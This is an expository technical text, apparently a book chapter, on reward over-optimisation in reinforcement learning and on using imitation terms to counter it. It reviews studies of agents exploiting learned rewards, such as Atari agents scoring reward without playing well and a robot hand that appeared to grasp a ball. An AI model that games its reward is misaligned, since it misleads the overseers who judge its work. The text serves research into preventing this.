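The programmed driving rewards were incomplete, but they never scored a crash as a success. A learned reward can make that kind of mistake. The Playhouse reward model was trained mostly on behaviour close to the cloned agent's, so its scores for other behaviour are less reliable. Suppose it wrongly scores waving a duck in front of the shelf as progress. The cloned agent almost never does this, so the error is harmless at first. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even when the score is wrong. If the policy learns to wave the duck, the learned reward keeps rising while the duck stays off the shelf, which is called over-optimisation.

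### Reward hacking in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues produced over-optimisation by taking the reward model from a successful run in each game, freezing it and training a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original ones, even though a fully trained reward model ought to make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse, with game scores collapsing while the modelled reward rose dramatically. The researchers partly blame imprecise timing, because a model that gives its reward slightly before or after the right moment may let an agent collect it without completing the task.

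Ibarz and colleagues do not say whether these agents kept the margin loss, which pushes the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above that of the others. In their main experiments the agents with demonstrations did keep it, so those results are more informative here. Human contractors compared the clips in some of those runs, and a program compared them using the true game score in others. Agents trained on the contractors' judgements did clearly worse than those trained on the program's in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the contractors penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Labelling mistakes also hurt its performance. In *Pong* and *Breakout* the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward was sometimes higher for dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

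In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the demonstrator averaged 74,374 points, but agents trained with the demonstrations, the margin loss and a learned reward scored about 500 because they never learned to come up for air. The researchers had removed the boundaries between games and added a small penalty for losing, and the agents gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than they lost to the penalty. The learned reward also failed to reflect how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting.

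The margin loss applies only in situations from the demonstrations, and even there a large enough reward can compete with it. The researchers rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 per step and set the margin to 1. With their discount of 0.99, a loophole that gives a reward of 0.05 at every step has a total discounted reward of 5.

In *Private Eye*, preference feedback did serious damage despite the margin loss. The remedy was to train the reward model on the demonstrations as well, which added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500. The resulting agents averaged 52,000 points, against 72,415 for the demonstrator. The margin loss could not make up for a bad reward, but it still helped, since scores in *Private Eye* and *Montezuma's Revenge* dropped when the researchers gradually removed it.

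### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation takes many human judgements, because people have to evaluate the policy repeatedly as it changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a language model with PPO to maximise a smaller model's score and tracked the gold reward.

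The gold reward first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the current policy to the starting policy, the curve is approximately

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gain reaches 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4. By a divergence of 55 it has vanished, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

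Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameter policies peaking at nearly the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues distinguish random noise in the reward model's scores from errors on responses unlike those in its training data. If the noise and the true reward follow bell curves of equal width, selecting responses that score 2 points higher raises the true reward by only 1 point on average. Such noise makes the gain smaller but cannot make the true reward decline. They attribute the decline mainly to the unfamiliar responses. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the model may keep giving longer answers higher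 scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They did not test a BC term, which could have a different effect because it also determines which direction the policy moves.

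Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on human comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward.

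More recent work measures how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified problem in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

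$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}.$$

A policy that stays very close to its starting point wastes some of the data. Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln M$, moving further from the starting point does not increase the true reward and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm grows slowly, so increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model rather than training a policy, and they used no human labels. Their formula is therefore a guide to how quickly returns diminish, not a way to calculate a safe KL divergence for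 an agent like the Playhouse solver.

### Imitation as a guard against uncertain rewards

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical argument that an imitation loss does protect against reward errors. Many reward functions fit the same human comparisons about equally well, but they disagree most about responses that the comparisons do not cover. The researchers therefore look for the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward.

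Let $a$ be the policy's response to a prompt $x$, and $a_0$ a response from a baseline, such as the responses that people preferred in the data. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Bigl\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,a)-r(x,a_0)\bigr]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the human comparisons, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are weights. The inner minimisation searches for a reward $r$ under which the policy scores poorly relative to the baseline. A reward that contradicts the comparisons has a high $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$, which limits the search. But the reward for a response that appears in no comparison can fall without raising that loss, so choosing that response does not improve the policy's score.

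The imitation loss appears when one solves for the policy. Under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, the maximisation and the minimisation can change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy has the same form as under the usual KL penalty, with each reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled by a factor $Z$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

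The policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty comes to $\beta\ln Z(x)$. Subtracting the baseline's reward $r(x,a_0)$ cancels $\beta\ln Z(x)$ and leaves $-\beta\ln\pi(a_0\mid x)$, plus a constant. This is a behaviour-cloning loss on the baseline responses. Substituting the same expression for $r$ into $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ gives the DPO loss, so the whole objective becomes

$$\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln\pi(a_0\mid x)\bigr]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

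Suppose there are three possible responses, with true rewards of 1 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a person preferred $a$ to $b$. The DPO loss is lowest when $b$ has probability zero, however the rest is divided between $a$ and $c$. A policy that splits its probability equally between $a$ and $c$ therefore minimises the DPO loss, even though $c$ is the worst response. Adding the imitation loss on $a$ rules out this policy, because that loss is lowest when $a$ has all the probability.

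Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The data cover a policy well if a reward function that is accurate on the comparisons in the dataset must also be fairly accurate when it compares that policy with the baseline. The data need not cover bad responses. With $N$ comparisons, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. The bound also contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. This factor is about 22,000 for a range of 5, so the theorem is better evidence of how the shortfall shrinks with more data than of how many comparisons a real system needs.

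In the paper's experiments, adding the imitation loss to DPO gave modest gains for two series of language models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the new models to the ones trained with DPO alone 56% of the time in one series and 54% in the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, which is too few to rule out chance. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. The new models also gave higher probability to the preferred responses, but the added loss directly trains them to do this.

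The theorem does not apply directly to the Playhouse. In the derivation, the reward changes with the policy, and the imitation loss comes from the search for an unfavourable reward. The Playhouse team trained its reward model first and then maximised its output, including any errors, without searching for less favourable rewards. Its BC term also copied everything the human solvers did, whereas Liu and colleagues copied only preferred responses. The theorem supports the idea that imitation can compensate for gaps in preference data, but it does not guarantee that a BC term will correct for errors in a fixed reward model.

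### When the reward model prefers the wrong action

A BC term may do little against a fixed error in the learned reward. Suppose people in some situation always take action A, which puts the duck on the shelf, but the reward model wrongly gives one point more to action B, which waves the duck in front of the shelf. As in the earlier case of an action that people never take, the best policy with a BC term of weight 0.1 chooses B 90% of the time, and the term only keeps A from disappearing.

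A KL penalty from the policy to the human distribution would rule out B, but in practice the penalty uses a reference network. The table shows how often the best policy chooses B if that network chooses it 1% of the time.

| Weight | BC term on human actions | KL penalty with reference network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 2.7% |

At low weights neither method stops the policy from choosing B. The BC term eliminates B only if its weight is at least as large as the error in the reward, and nobody knows the size of that error in advance.

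Raising the weight has a drawback. Neither the imitation term nor a strict ban on actions that people never take can distinguish a mistake from an improvement, because only the reward provides that information. Suppose B is instead a quicker way of putting the duck on the shelf that no human solver thought of, and it deserves the extra point. The calculation is the same, so a weight of 1 would prevent the policy from learning the better method. A strict ban would rule out all such discoveries.

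### Rare behaviour with extreme rewards

If a few rare responses have enormous reward errors, even a very small KL divergence may allow over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards, meaning those for which the probability of exceeding a value $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

The proof builds a policy that almost always behaves like the reference policy but occasionally does something with an extreme reward. Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and the new policy raises that probability to $10/t$. Since each of these rewards is more than $t$, together they contribute more than 10 to the average. The KL divergence is approximately

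$$\frac{10}{t}\ln\frac{10/t}{t^{-3}}.$$

The table compares this with a light-tailed reward, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, but not the light one, the policy can get the same increase in learned reward with almost no divergence by choosing behaviour that is more extreme, but choosing it less often. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before in all but one case in 100,000.

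Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Two public reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text to which one of the models would give an unusually high reward. Making the highest-reward text they found account for 1% of a policy's outputs would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

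Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of over-optimisation. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell anyway, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the true reward. Responses with the largest errors may also tend to be bad. The theorem shows only that harmful policies with a small divergence exist, and training may not find them. A reward with an upper limit avoids the problem, but it can create a new error if extreme outcomes matter, as they do in trading shares.

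A BC term discourages rare behaviour less than a KL penalty does. If people always choose A and the policy does something else with a small probability $q$, the BC loss rises by about $q$, however unusual the other behaviour is. The KL penalty rises more when that behaviour is less likely under the reference policy. As in the duck example, one reward error larger than the BC term's weight is enough to change the policy, whether or not the error distribution has a heavy tail.

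### Fresh human labels

Since neither term distinguishes good departures from bad ones, people have to judge the new behaviour and correct the reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. In their normal procedure, annotators kept comparing clips from the current agent, and human contractors labelled new clips about every six hours. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in those clips, and the reward model learned from the labels to stop rewarding it. Scores sometimes dropped for a while before the reward model was corrected.

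Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the predicted gain is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k).$$

In the earlier example, a policy that reached a divergence of 55 in one round lost its whole gain. Two rounds would leave it with a gain of about 2.6. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It cannot hold for any number of rounds, because it implies that adding rounds could increase the gain without limit.

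*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated the problem. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation. The Playhouse team also restarted this way in its tower-building experiment, where a second round of labels produced a better agent.

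New labels also have to be correct. The contractors who rewarded hitting the ball in *Pong* would have kept rewarding it in later rounds. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own curves don't include errors of this kind, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition.

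## When the imitation term can be weakened or dropped

Fresh human labels make a learned reward more reliable, which reduces the need to keep the policy close to human recordings. Keeping the BC term in the objective until the end of training also has drawbacks.

### What a permanent term costs

Where people always take an action that earns $\Delta$ less reward than another, a BC term of weight $\lambda$ below $\Delta$ keeps the best policy taking it with probability $\lambda/\Delta$. Each such choice gives up $\Delta$, so the average loss per decision is

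$$\frac{\lambda}{\Delta}\times\Delta = \lambda.$$

The policy loses $\lambda$ in expected reward per decision, however much better the other action is. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an advantage of 1, it chooses the worse action 10% of the time, so it would complete a task that needs 20 correct decisions in a row only 12% of the time. Halving $\lambda$ halves the loss per decision, but only setting it to zero removes the loss.

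The imitation term also uses part of every update to train on situations the agent may no longer encounter. In the Playhouse, half the steps in each update came from human recordings, so a solver that has learned to walk straight to the duck still trains on people searching the wrong room or standing still. Even where the policy already matches people and the gradients from these steps cancel on average, each one adds noise to weights that the policy uses elsewhere.

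### Language models that forget little

These drawbacks are worth accepting if reinforcement learning would otherwise erase the skills learned by imitation, as it did in NetHack. With large pretrained models, it often erases very little.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They trained some copies with supervised learning on given answers and others with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. For GRPO, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They also trained the robot model OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

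Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to its starting point. Suppose a model is given a handwritten 4 and any even digit counts as a correct answer. It starts by answering "4" with probability 0.6, "2" and "8" with 0.1 each, and an odd digit with 0.2. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning scales up the probabilities of the correct answers in proportion, to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The KL divergence from the new policy to the old one is $\ln(1/0.8)=0.22$.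 Supervised training on labels that are always "2" gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)=2.3$.

The team proved that policy gradients reach the solution closest to the original model under simplifying assumptions, then tested the idea on a small network that could recognise digits and clothing. They trained it further on the even-or-odd task and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence from the original model to the new one, measured only on digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation.

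Supervised training can also cause little forgetting if its data are close to what the model already does. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the smallest divergence from the original model, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so penalties for wrong answers did not explain the difference between reinforcement learning and ordinary supervised training.

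In *Retaining by Doing*, a Princeton team made a similar comparison using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve an arithmetic puzzle. A program checked every answer during reinforcement learning. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tests, including mathematics and safety. A negative loss is an improvement.

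| Model and task | Gain, supervised | Loss, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

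The Princeton experiments normally used GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.05, but removing the penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Divergence did not always predict forgetting in these experiments, so the explanation in *RL's Razor* may be incomplete.

The case against a BC term rests on the last column, because the supervised models were trained to copy answers to the new task, not old data. If reinforcement learning lowers the model's scores on other tests by less than a point, there is almost no loss for a BC term to prevent.

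### Robots that learn one task after another

Large robot models can behave similarly. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA on one simulated task after another, using GRPO and a reward for success. They froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which add the product of two much thinner matrices to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$, giving $W_0 + BA$.

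Forgetting here is the average drop in a task's success rate, in percentage points, after the robot had moved on to other tasks. One of the alternatives tested was replaying expert demonstrations of earlier tasks, which is close to using a behaviour cloning term.

| Set of tasks | Final success, no replay | Forgetting, no replay | Final success, with replay | Forgetting, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
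| Spatial relations | 81.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | 0.6 |
| Different objects | 93.2% | 1.0 | 88.8% | 4.5 |
| Longer tasks | 89.8% | −2.4 | 88.8% | −0.2 |

Replay brought no benefit. Without it, success on tasks the robot had never practised also rose, by 3 to 6 points. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the team changed the camera position, lighting, task order or robot model, and the robot retained its skills well over a sequence of 30 tasks.

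However, this stability disappeared when the team changed any one of three parts of the method. They tested this on the spatial tasks.

| Change to the method | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| A network with 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| Training all the weights instead of adapters | 7.3% | 40.9 |

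The small network's forgetting score looks moderate only because it measures the drop from the level reached after practising each task, and a network that never learns a task well can show only a small drop. The small network's average success ended 54 points below where it started.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a large network's weights can change in many directions without disturbing old skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated the old tasks' sensitivity to changes along the new task's gradient at 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. Adapters seem to help by preventing very large changes in a few layers. Their low rank was not essential, since the forgetting score was still only 0.6 when the rank was raised from 32 to 512.

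When robots learn new tasks by imitation instead, old data help much more. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested two large robot models on tasks from the same benchmark. Without replay, they lost 56 to 76 points on earlier tasks. When training included a fifth of the old demonstrations, they lost at most 8 points and sometimes improved. With only 2%, they lost around 10 to 20 points, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50.

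### Cloning the agent's own data

Continued cloning can also do serious harm, as it did when Islam and colleagues trained agents to copy their own recent behaviour instead of the original data. The team also tried stopping the cloning loss at different points during a million steps of practice.

| When cloning stopped | Success with two cubes | Success moving a ball |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 85% | 71% |
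| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Stopping the imitation loss late still helped, but the model did not fully recover. In a separate test, filling the agent's memory with 25,000 steps of its own behaviour before training also reduced the damage, but stopping the loss worked better.

Training on human data moves the policy back towards human behaviour, but training on fresh data from the policy itself does not change it on average. If $h$ is the share of people who choose an action and $p$ is the policy's probability of choosing it, the average push on the action's logit is $h-p$. When the policy copies its own choices, $p$ replaces $h$ and the average push is $p-p=0$. Suppose half of all people turn left and the policy has drifted to turning left 80% of the time. Human recordings push it back towards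 50%, but its own recordings contain 80% left turns, so they don't change it on average.

The situation was worse in the algorithm where a value network chose among the cloned model's proposals. Suppose the model proposes two actions, each equally likely to be left or right, and the value network wrongly prefers left. The agent turns right only if both proposals are right, so it turns left 75% of the time. If the model copies these choices and the process repeats, the share of left turns rises to 94% and then to 99.6%. By the time the value network learns that right is better, the model hardly ever proposes it.

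The experiments showed this narrowing. Within 100,000 steps, the cloned model had become much worse at predicting actions in the original data. Its actions became less varied, and the value network, which now received data from only a narrow range of behaviour, became worse at distinguishing good situations from bad ones. The same collapse happened with robot demonstrations recorded by six people.

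A model can learn by cloning its own behaviour if a reward selects what to copy. The Princeton team had language models generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest. The models were at least as accurate as those given ordinary supervised training, and they forgot little or nothing. They forgot much more when they generated all their answers before training began. Filtering turns the cloning loss into a simple form of reinforcement learning, since it makes successful answers more probable and the others less so.

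Switching off the cloning loss also did not remove every imitation term. In another of the algorithms, a second network chose the actions, and an extra loss kept it close to the frozen cloned model. Without that loss, success fell to zero. Islam and colleagues therefore give a reason to stop cloning when the original data are gone, but not to drop every loss that keeps the policy close to the original behaviour.

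When the original data remained available, continued cloning usually worked well, and freezing the model often came close to its results without matching them. In one of the exceptions, the cloned model used diffusion, which generates an action by gradually removing noise. Continued cloning on a mixture of old and new data then drove success in the ball task towards zero, while the frozen model kept improving.

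### Why the results differ

The strongest evidence for keeping an imitation term comes from NetHack and from robots trained in simulation, and the strongest evidence against it from large language models and large robot models. These studies differ in several ways at once.

Model size matters, but a large model can still lose abilities in training. The Playhouse agent had 71 million parameters, much closer to the small robot network than to the 7-billion-parameter model. InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters and still lost 18 points on a reading test during training with a KL penalty, although some of that loss may have come from the earlier supervised stage.

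Adapters are not always needed to limit forgetting, and they are not always enough. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed their models' weight matrices at full rank, yet the models forgot little. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) trained adapters for a Minecraft agent, containing about 2% of the cloned policy's parameters. They report that a KL penalty was still important for preventing early forgetting, but give no figures for training without it.

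A competent starting policy needs to change less. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the closest policy that always succeeds has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from the starting policy, where $p$ is the initial success rate. The robot in *Simple Recipe Works* started at 57% on the spatial tasks, which gives a divergence of 0.56. For a policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence would be 6.9. A competent agent can also reach and practise the later parts of a task, which the NetHack clone could rarely do.

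The type of reward probably matters too. With a verified reward and GRPO, the reward stops changing the policy on a task once every attempt succeeds, because no attempt scores above the average. With a learned reward, the policy can usually keep finding behaviour that scores slightly higher, which gives it more opportunity to forget and to over-optimise. None of these studies measures forgetting under both kinds of reward with the same model, so this explanation is untested.

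What the agent practises may matter as much as any of these. The tasks in *Simple Recipe Works* share a robot and many movements, so practising one exercises skills needed for others. The RL-Co robots practised only on simulated images and lost the ability to act on real ones, even with most of the model frozen.

The Playhouse agent started out competent, but it was small, it was trained without adapters, and its reward came from a learned model. It therefore differs from the cases where reinforcement learning alone caused little forgetting.

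### Reducing the weight over time

Instead of choosing between a permanent term and none, engineers can start with a high weight and reduce it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, did this for language models with a method called CHORD. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}},$$

where $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps and then stays there. The imitation data were answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger language model, so the term was meant to teach new skills as well as guide exploration.

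With a constant $\mu$ of 0.5 or 0.1, the model earned less reward than with the decaying weight and could do worse than with reinforcement learning alone. A constant 0.02 did less damage but didn't help significantly. DeepSeek-R1's mathematical answers were about nine times as long as the model's own, so a constant imitation term kept pushing the model towards a very different way of writing. This conflict should be milder in the Playhouse, where the agent began as a clone of the people whose recordings it continued to copy.

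Zhang and colleagues also tried a second version, which keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 but gives each token in the imitation loss the weight $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy currently gives it. This reduces the effect of tokens that the policy already expects and of those it finds very unlikely. If the program treats the weight as a fixed number, the push on the token's logit is

$$p(1-p)\times(1-p) = p(1-p)^2.$$

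The push is strongest when $p$ is one third. When $p$ is 1%, the push is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for ordinary cloning. Such a small push avoids sudden changes towards an unfamiliar expert, but it would protect old skills poorly. If reinforcement learning had reduced the probability of a useful human action to 1%, this version would do almost nothing to raise it again.

The table compares the methods on mathematics (AMC and AIME) and general reasoning (MMLU-Pro) with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on software tool use with a 3-billion-parameter model.

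| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use | Tokens per mathematical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 | 659 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 | 1,423 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 | 4,830 |
| CHORD with decaying weight | 60.8 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 | 6,081 |
| CHORD with token weights | 62.5 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 | 2,444 |

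Both versions improved performance in mathematics and beat reinforcement learning alone on medical questions whose answers a program could not check. However, the decaying weight gave a lower score for general reasoning than reinforcement learning alone. It also left the model writing answers almost as long as DeepSeek-R1's, so a mostly temporary imitation term can have a lasting effect on style. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting $\mu$ according to the current reward, so that imitation faded as the model improved, but this worked only after a lot of tuning.

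In Minecraft, the decaying term mainly protected skills the agent already had. The KL weight of the agent that learned to make diamond pickaxes fell from 0.2 to 0.027 over about 4,000 iterations. Nottingham and colleagues started at 0.1 and reduced the weight by 0.1% per iteration, so it halved about every 690 iterations. In the 2026 OpenVLA experiments, both the BC term and the KL penalty fell to zero.

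How fast the imitation term should decay depends on how long the agent takes to reach the skills it might lose. If the agent first reaches a later part of the task after 2,000 iterations, the term still has 37% of its starting weight under the first Minecraft schedule and 14% under the second. Once the agent practises a skill regularly, the reward can maintain it and the term can fade. The reward cannot maintain a skill that never appears in the rollouts, so even a slow decay eventually leaves that skill unprotected. With a learned reward, a fading term also gives the policy more freedom late in training, when its behaviour may be furthest from anything people have rated.

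### Game agents after the Playhouse

Sometimes the agent is meant to behave differently from the people in the data, and a BC term on all the human data would work against that aim. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, cloned a 103-million-parameter policy from 9,875 hours of play in the video game *Bleeding Edge*. At the start of a match, players run to one of three pads that launch them onto the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose the same pad.

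The cloned agent reached some pad in 56% of attempts. Further cloning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89% and spread the runs more evenly across the pads. The team then trained a reward model to score runs higher if they reached the chosen pad, using automatic labels instead of human judgements. The reward model started from the agent's own network and needed only about 100 comparisons to predict more than 90% of preferences correctly. The policy then learned from its own runs using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with one reward per complete run.

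A permanent BC term on the balanced runs would work against this goal. In a simplified model, the choice of pad is a single decision, with a reward of 1 for the chosen pad and 0 for the others. The best policy then picks the chosen pad 94% of the time with a BC weight of 0.1, but only 58% of the time with a weight of 1. Copying only runs to the chosen pad would remove the conflict, but would require enough demonstrations of exactly the behaviour the designers want.

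Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 also learned by imitation first and reinforcement learning second, but it has less need for a permanent BC term because it started from Gemini, a broadly trained model, and used a verified reward. These features give less protection to skills that the practice tasks don't use, so an agent meant for many different games could still lose those skills.
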